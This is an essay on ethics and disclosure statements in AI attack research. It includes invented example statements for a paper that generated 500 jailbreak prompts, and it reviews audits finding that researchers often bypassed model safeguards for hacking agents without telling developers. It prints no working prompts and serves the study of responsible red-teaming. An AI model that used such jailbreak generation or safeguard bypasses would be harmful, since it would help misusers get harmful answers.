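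The statement also understates the remaining harm, which it describes as mainly "adversarial adaptation of high-level ideas". According to the open science appendix, the team releases the search program's complete source code, configuration files and system prompts. As with GPTFUZZER, someone who wants new templates can run the program. A reader can spot this problem only because the appendix lists the artefacts clearly.

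A fuller list of stakeholders might have helped the team notice it. The statement mentions misuse several times, but misusers are not among the five groups it lists. If the team had included them, it would have had to ask what misusers could do with the released code.

The team gives one reason for both conducting and publishing the research, which is that the benefits outweigh the risks "under reasonable assumptions about defensive uptake". If the main assumption is that developers will train their models against the templates, they can do that with the private copies. That would be a reason to send developers the database, but not to publish the code.

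The team adds that weighing outcomes and respecting rights both support its decision, but it doesn't explain how respecting rights supports it. Where the two might conflict, the team promises to prioritise minimising harm and protecting people's rights. This wouldn't help the researchers with the medical implant, because those two aims conflict in their case.

To its credit, the team writes that if future evidence pointed to net harm, the better course would be to restrict further release or withhold sensitive details. To make this statement useful, the team could name a specific observation and how it would respond. For example, it might promise to take down the repository if a developer reported finding the program's output in its own logs.

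### Two statements for an invented paper

Suppose a team runs three published attack frameworks on four models and produces 500 new attack prompts. Everything about this paper is invented, including the numbers. The team might write:

> We evaluate only published attacks, so this work introduces no new risks. We followed responsible disclosure practices and notified the affected vendors. Sensitive materials are available to qualified researchers on reasonable request. We believe the benefits of this research outweigh its potential harms.

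Or it might write:

> We ran three published attack frameworks on two commercial models, from Companies A and B, and two downloadable models, from Companies C and D. They produced 500 new prompts that an automatic judge marked as successful. We read the answers to a random 100 of these prompts, and 81 contained usable harmful information. In February, the best public prompts we could find got harmful answers to 22 of our 100 test requests from Company A's model and 30 from Company B's. Adding our prompts raised these totals to 47 and 61. Our prompts add little for the downloadable models, because public copies without safety training answered 98 of the 100 requests when asked directly. On 2 March we sent each company the prompts that worked on its model. Company A reproduced the attacks on 10 March and updated its filter on 20 April. Company B did not answer our three messages. Company C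 plans to use the prompts in training its next model, and Company D sent an automatic reply. When we repeated the test on 18 May, adding our prompts raised the total from 15 to 28 for Company A and from 30 to 60 for Company B. We posted this paper on 8 June. Researchers can request the restricted prompts through the archive that holds them. They must describe their project and agree not to pass the files on, but they do not need a university address. Two of us decide within 30 days, and we post the number of requests granted and refused. Someone who can install software could run the same frameworks and produce similar prompts in about a day. Company B's model is still vulnerable, and an approved researcher could leak the files. We did the study because nobody had tested these frameworks on current models. We are publishing the results because Company B's customers cannot protect themselves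 from a weakness they do not know about. We will repeat the test every six months and open the restricted files once our prompts add no more than five requests to either company's total. If either company tells us that misusers have our prompts, we will stop granting access while we investigate. One of us has worked as a consultant for Company A, and this paper is part of a student's doctorate.

The longer version would also have a table of artefacts:

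| Artefact | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test requests | Already public; we list their identifiers | We did not write them |
| Scripts and settings for the frameworks | Public | A coding agent rebuilt them in two hours from the earlier papers and code |
| 322 prompts that worked only on the downloadable models | Public | Copies without safety training already answer such requests, and each prompt failed five times on each commercial model |
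| 178 prompts that worked on a commercial model | Restricted | Anyone could copy and paste them, and both models are still vulnerable |
| Models' answers | Reviewers only | Misusers could use the text directly |
| Judge's verdicts | Public | Readers can recalculate our success rates |

Authors submitting under USENIX's 2027 rules could put this table in the open science appendix even if they leave out the ethics appendix.

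The short version's claim of "no new risks" is false. The frameworks were public, but the 500 prompts weren't, and adding them more than doubled the number of requests that Company A's model would answer. The longer version gives a baseline for each commercial model and reports what old and new prompts achieve together, since someone misusing the model can try both. It also lets readers correct for the judge's mistakes. If 81% of the prompts really work, the team has about 405 working prompts rather than 500.

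The phrase "sensitive materials" could mean all the prompts or only a few. The table lists the team's decision about each artefact, so readers can compare it with what is in the repository. It also shows that the team had different reasons for withholding the prompts and the answers. If both companies fixed their models, the reason for withholding the prompts would no longer apply, but the answers would be as harmful as before.

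Readers can work out from the longer version that the companies had 98 days' notice and that only one of the four has changed anything. A real statement would name the companies, so a reader could ask them whether the account was accurate.

The words "qualified" and "reasonable" in the short version would let the team turn down anyone. An independent researcher can see from the longer version that they are eligible and when to expect an answer. Readers could later use the running count of requests to check whether the team had kept its promise.

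The short version mentions "potential harms" but doesn't name any. In the longer one, the team admits that someone could produce similar prompts in a day, which weakens its case for restricting them. Some readers may conclude that the restriction is pointless, and others that the team should have waited for Company B. Readers can debate these points because the team described the remaining harm and explained why it published. They can also take the team's interests into account, as Kohno and colleagues recommend, because it disclosed the consulting work and the doctorate.

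A reviewer might still object to the public release of the 322 prompts because the team tried each one only five times on each commercial model. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five times. The reviewer could ask for 50 attempts per prompt on each model, which would cut the chance of such a prompt failing every time to about 0.5%.

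## What audits of published statements found

Real papers usually disclose far less than the longer of these two invented statements. Four recent studies give an idea of how much less. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers that present offensive agents. Hantke and colleagues traced the history of conference rules through 99 calls for papers, searched 25 years of papers for ethics-related words, and interviewed 20 researchers about whether the rules help.

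| Study | Papers examined | Papers that discuss ethics | Papers that report telling a vendor or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 on language security, 2019 to 2024 | 39 | None |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 on all kinds of security, 2024 | 315 | 257 mention disclosing flaws |
| Happe and Cito | 54 on offensive agents, 2023 to 2026 | 37 | One about software flaws, three about dangerous model capabilities |
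| Hantke and colleagues | All papers from the four conferences, 2000 to 2024 | 22.3% of those from 2024, by keyword | Not counted |

These figures don't show which field is most careful. Everyone in Happe and Cito's sample built a program that breaks into computers, so they had an obvious reason to mention ethics, whereas many of the papers Sri Ramulu and colleagues read contain only proofs or designs for safer systems.

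### How many papers discuss ethics

Of the 1,154 security papers from 2024, 839 (73%) didn't discuss ethics, 270 had a separate section on it, and 45 discussed it elsewhere. Most of the 839 offered theory, system designs or ways of finding flaws, and neither reported a specific flaw nor studied people, so the omission is often unsurprising.

Of the 116 papers with human participants, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. Researchers who study people have review boards, consent forms and years of examples to follow. Papers on language model attacks usually have no human participants, so their authors have much less to follow and nobody at their university asks them to discuss ethics.

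Papers that discussed ethics often did not weigh harms against benefits or describe reducing the risks. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found 159 papers (14%) that did either, a generous count because it includes some that said only that their research harmed nobody. Only 36 papers named the Menlo Report. A few claimed to follow ethical guidelines without saying which ones.

Three people coded the first 30 papers together, and two then coded independently in batches. After 460 papers, one person coded each remaining paper, though the lead author checked a random tenth of the total. This process is probably good enough for deciding whether a paper has an ethics section. Deciding whether it balances harms and benefits takes more judgement, so the 14% is less certain.

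The keyword search by Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related terms in 22.3% of the 2024 papers from the same conferences, a rough check on the 27% that human readers had found. Both methods found the highest share at USENIX Security. The keywords were largely absent until the late 2000s, so authors clearly write about ethics more than they used to. Hantke and colleagues warn that some of the growth may come from an increase in research on people, which would raise the average even if attack papers hadn't changed.

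Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 papers from language-processing conferences and journals, where many researchers have no background in security. If a paper had no ethics section, they read its introduction, conclusion and limitations, then searched the whole text for "ethic". They still found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers. Only 37% of the papers mentioned misuse. Papers on backdoors mentioned it most often, and papers on adversarial inputs, which trick a model into a wrong answer, mentioned it least.

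Some papers in their sample denied that there was any risk, especially those that presented defences. One team called its defence impossible to misuse, but another pointed out that attackers could study a published defence to learn how to get around it.

Lent and colleagues estimate that their sample covers roughly 35% of the language-security papers at the main conferences. But they searched for terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", not "jailbreak", so their results are better evidence about older kinds of attack than about the sets of working prompts that raise the hardest release decisions today.

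### Telling companies, and releasing code

None of the 80 language papers reported coordinated disclosure, compared with 257 (22%) of the 1,154 security papers. Part of the difference is that many of the language papers attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old public ones such as BERT, for which a report might achieve little. But Lent and colleagues found that papers on newer commercial models also reported no disclosure, even though the developers could have used the information. Language researchers had apparently not yet adopted security researchers' habit of coordinated disclosure.

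In Happe and Cito's sample of teams that build hacking tools, one team found new software flaws and reported them to the vendors. Nine teams, including Happe and Cito in their own first paper on the subject, got a language model past its safeguards so that it would help with hacking, and none said they had told the model's developer. Three other teams did contact developers about dangerous capabilities they had seen. Happe and Cito think researchers treat a bypass as a by-product of getting the agent to work.

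Failing to report a bypass may be less serious than failing to report a software flaw if the bypass uses a well-known technique, but the audit doesn't record how old each bypass was or whether it worked surprisingly well.

The two audits also disagree about code. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of their papers had no usable public code, and they count this as a shortcoming because defenders then have to rebuild the attack. Happe and Cito treat public code as something that attackers can use directly. In their sample:

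- 21 papers (39%) released the code.
- 6 (11%) didn't release the full code but printed offensive prompts in the paper.
- 4 (7%) withheld the code or restricted access to it, and gave security as the reason.
- 23 (43%) said nothing about whether the code was available.

A team that posts its attack code therefore does well in one audit and badly in the other. Neither score is much use without the team's reasons, and Lent and colleagues recommend that authors who withhold code explain why in the paper. For the 23 papers that give no reason, a reader can't tell whether the authors were worried about misuse, wanted to sell the tool, or hadn't cleaned up the code for release. A mandatory open science appendix, like the one at USENIX Security, should at least get authors to state their reasons.

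### Recognising misuse and doing something about it

Happe and Cito's main finding is that authors recognise the danger of their agents much more often than they do anything about it. The study covers 54 papers, 35 found by searching Scopus, a database of published research, and 19 by following citations of two early papers. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks and programs that only write exploits because they wanted papers whose main contribution was an agent that carries out attacks.

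They then coded each paper on eleven points, taken mostly from the Menlo Report and the conference rules for 2026. The points include whether the paper has an ethics section, who it says is affected, whether it recognises dual use, how it protected the experiment, and what it advises defenders to do. On most points, a paper could score "explicit", "partial" or "absent". For example, a paper scored "partial" on dual use if it only mentioned the issue, and "explicit" if it described a concrete case of misuse.

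By this count, 31 papers (57%) recognised dual use at least partly, while eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse. Happe and Cito describe the gap as roughly four to one. The measures that counted as concrete were reporting a new software flaw, reporting a safeguard bypass, restricting the release for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models.

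Of the 31 papers that recognised the danger, seven reported a concrete measure, nine offered only generic advice such as hardening systems, and 15 reported nothing. This breakdown is clearer than the ratio, which compares two overlapping groups. An eighth paper reported a concrete measure but never mentioned dual use.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a measure. Only one paper had new software flaws to report and only nine had deliberately bypassed a safeguard, so most teams could qualify only by restricting the release or writing specialised advice. If generic advice counts too, a third of all the papers qualify, and the gap shrinks to less than two to one. Happe and Cito also calculate the ratio under the most charitable assumptions, which are that every team with unreleased code was being cautious and every team that protected its own laboratory was trying to prevent misuse.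 That ratio is 1.37 to one. The true figure is probably in between, since some of the teams that gave no reason must have had security reasons, but it's hard to believe that all of them did.

Happe and Cito's data can't show whether recognising dual use makes papers more likely to take concrete measures, though they suggest it makes no difference. Seven of the 31 papers that recognised dual use took a concrete measure (23%), compared with one of the 23 that didn't recognise it (4%). In a sample this small, the difference could easily have arisen by chance, but it could also be real.

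Other results depend less on definitions. In 91% of the papers, the authors described how they kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment, for instance by running it in an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These precautions protect the researchers and their immediate surroundings, but someone who downloads the agent can run it anywhere and remove the approval step. Only four papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to go ahead.

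Only two papers acknowledged that better models would make their agent more dangerous. The others' omission is serious because users can swap a newer model into many of these agents. Code that worked poorly with 2023 models may work much better with a 2026 model, without any changes.

Happe coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers again from the same instructions, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement. This check would catch many mistakes, but it is weaker than having a second person code every paper independently. Five of the 54 papers are by Happe, Cito or both, so they were partly assessing their own work.

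They turn their results into a checklist for papers on offensive agents:

- Give ethics its own titled section.
- Name several stakeholders and explain how the work affects each.
- Weigh the harms against the benefits, and state why you continued the research and why you published it.
- Reduce each harm or list it as unreduced, including harm from other people's use of the agent.
- Describe concrete ways in which someone could misuse the agent.
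- Consider how better models would change the analysis.
- Consult an ethics board if the study involves people or third-party systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet.
- Report software flaws to vendors and safeguard bypasses to model developers.
- Tell defenders how to protect themselves against the agent.

The advice about the public internet is new and sensible, since an agent that can reach a test server can also reach a stranger's server by mistake. But the checklist has no item for stating what a paper releases and why, which 43% of the papers in the audit failed to do.

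### What a sentence in a paper proves

These audits mostly measure what authors wrote. In interviews, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that researchers often think about ethics much more than their papers suggest. Several had dropped projects because they couldn't find an acceptable way to do them, and audits of published papers miss those projects. Others made careful decisions while designing a study but never wrote them down, perhaps partly for lack of space.

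The interviews are biased, because people who agree to talk about research ethics probably care about it more than most. They may also describe their own conduct favorably. Still, the interviews show that a missing ethics paragraph is weak evidence of carelessness. Happe and Cito make a similar point about their own audit, in which "absent" means a gap in reporting and is not an accusation.

A written claim can be weak evidence too. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) presents a program that automatically finds attacks on language models. The researchers say in their ethics statement that they reported all the vulnerabilities they found to the relevant model providers before publication, but they don't name the providers, give any dates or describe any replies. The appendix containing the statement also prints the code for one successful attack, and the statement doesn't explain why.

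*ADVERSA*, by contrast, gives a reason for not notifying any companies. An audit that records only whether authors reported a vulnerability would credit *AutoRedTeamer* but not *ADVERSA*. Yet readers of *ADVERSA* know what happened and can dispute the decision, while those of *AutoRedTeamer* have to trust the authors' account. Audits would be more informative if they also recorded when authors decided against disclosure and explained why.

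In one of the four studies, Lent and colleagues checked whether code had actually been released. They followed the links to each paper's code and noted which were broken and which led to a repository containing only a description. Claims about disclosure would be harder to check this way, but an auditor could ask authors for the dates of their messages or ask the companies whether they received them.

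One researcher who reviews papers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically." This person said reviewers can only determine whether the authors addressed the issues in their write-up. That may be slightly too pessimistic for attack papers, because a reviewer who can see the repository knows what the team has released, though not how the team treated its junior members.

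### Copied statements

Two of the junior researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues admitted that they had filled mandatory ethics sections with text copied from other papers or written by a language model. One senior interviewee thought vague sections were a temporary problem that reviewers' comments would fix. Another expected strict enforcement to make things worse, and compared it to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse the same password everywhere.

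We can't estimate how common copying is from two admissions among 20 volunteers. The real rate could be higher, because people don't like to admit copying and the sample probably leans towards researchers who take ethics seriously.

Copied ethics statements do little harm in low-risk papers. If a paper makes a theorem prover slightly faster, "we see no ethical issues" is an adequate statement even if it was copied. But one researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues objected to requiring an ethics section in every paper, because these sections lose value if they become boilerplate.

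### What happened at NeurIPS in 2020

The machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a mandate in 2020, five years before USENIX Security did. It required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". NeurIPS had allowed this for work with no foreseeable application, and the rate was highest among theoretical papers, at 25%. Authors also wrote more about good consequences than bad ones. Words similar to "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement, and words similar to "negative" appeared 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure of candour, but the result fits the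 incentives, since few authors want to give reviewers reasons to worry.

The mandate also had some success. Three-quarters of the theoretical papers included a real statement although their authors could have skipped it, and Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors investigated possible harms thoroughly. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that authors had limited official guidance.

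Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed it played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent expected statements to become "pro forma with time" as people looked to earlier papers for inspiration. Another said the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples.

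A separate process that began the same year had the most visible effects. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and a group of advisers then examined the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revised their statement or removed problematic datasets. Removing a dataset, unlike describing its risks, changes what the public can download. But the 13 papers were a tiny share of the more than 9,000 submissions that year.

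NeurIPS dropped the mandatory statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility.

### Whether mandates work

Happe and Cito predict that the new rules at security conferences will improve documentation more than they reduce misuse. Most of the rules call for a list of stakeholders and possible harms, which a team can write without changing its release. Other rules often won't apply. For example, a test in an isolated laboratory involves no human participants for a review board to protect, and an agent that uses known exploits reveals no new flaw to report. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask directly about the conditions of release and the advice to defenders.

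Interviews by Hantke and colleagues give some support for making ethics sections mandatory. One interviewee said that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. An optional section can't reach these authors, because they would skip it. More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers.

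Reflection while writing an ethics statement comes too late for a study that has already mistreated its participants, but a team with an attack paper usually hasn't released its prompts and code by then. A doctoral student who has to list the people affected by a jailbreak generator may think of people who could misuse it and decide to keep part of it private.

The opponents' best argument is about the burden on researchers. Six of the 20 interviewees thought some work, such as cryptography or the analysis of code on the researcher's own machine, didn't need a detailed discussion. Two pointed out that few submissions had raised serious concerns, and didn't want to burden everyone because of the misconduct of a few. Half complained that the same conference changes its guidelines every year. One chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the mandate, mainly because the conference rejected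 papers over it without review.

Hantke and colleagues still recommend keeping the sections mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions, about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could use the answers to certify that their paper needs no further discussion. This seems a better compromise than the fully optional appendix that USENIX has adopted for 2027, because it would take a few minutes for a harmless paper and still make anyone writing a jailbreak paper stop and think.

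Happe and Cito's prediction is probably right about rules that require authors to discuss harm, since the NeurIPS statements show that authors can easily meet such a rule with a paragraph of general remarks. The prediction is less convincing for rules that require facts, such as what the team released, whom it notified and when. A team that had notified nobody would have to say so or lie, and some teams would presumably notify someone to avoid that choice.

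Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing statements from before and after the 2025 USENIX mandate. Hantke and colleagues stopped their keyword count at 2024 because the mandate would have distorted it. Counting ethics sections would be pointless, since their number must rise when a conference rejects papers without one. A useful study would count optional measures, such as restricting access to working prompts or repeating the attack after the developer has had time to respond. It would also need attack papers from conferences whose rules didn't change for comparison, because authors everywhere may be getting more careful.

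Such a study would have to be larger than the audit of offensive agents. Suppose 15% of attack papers reported a concrete measure against misuse before a mandate, and 30% did so afterwards. Researchers would need about 120 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level. They will also be able to examine USENIX Security's 2027 papers to see which practices authors keep up when the ethics appendix is optional.
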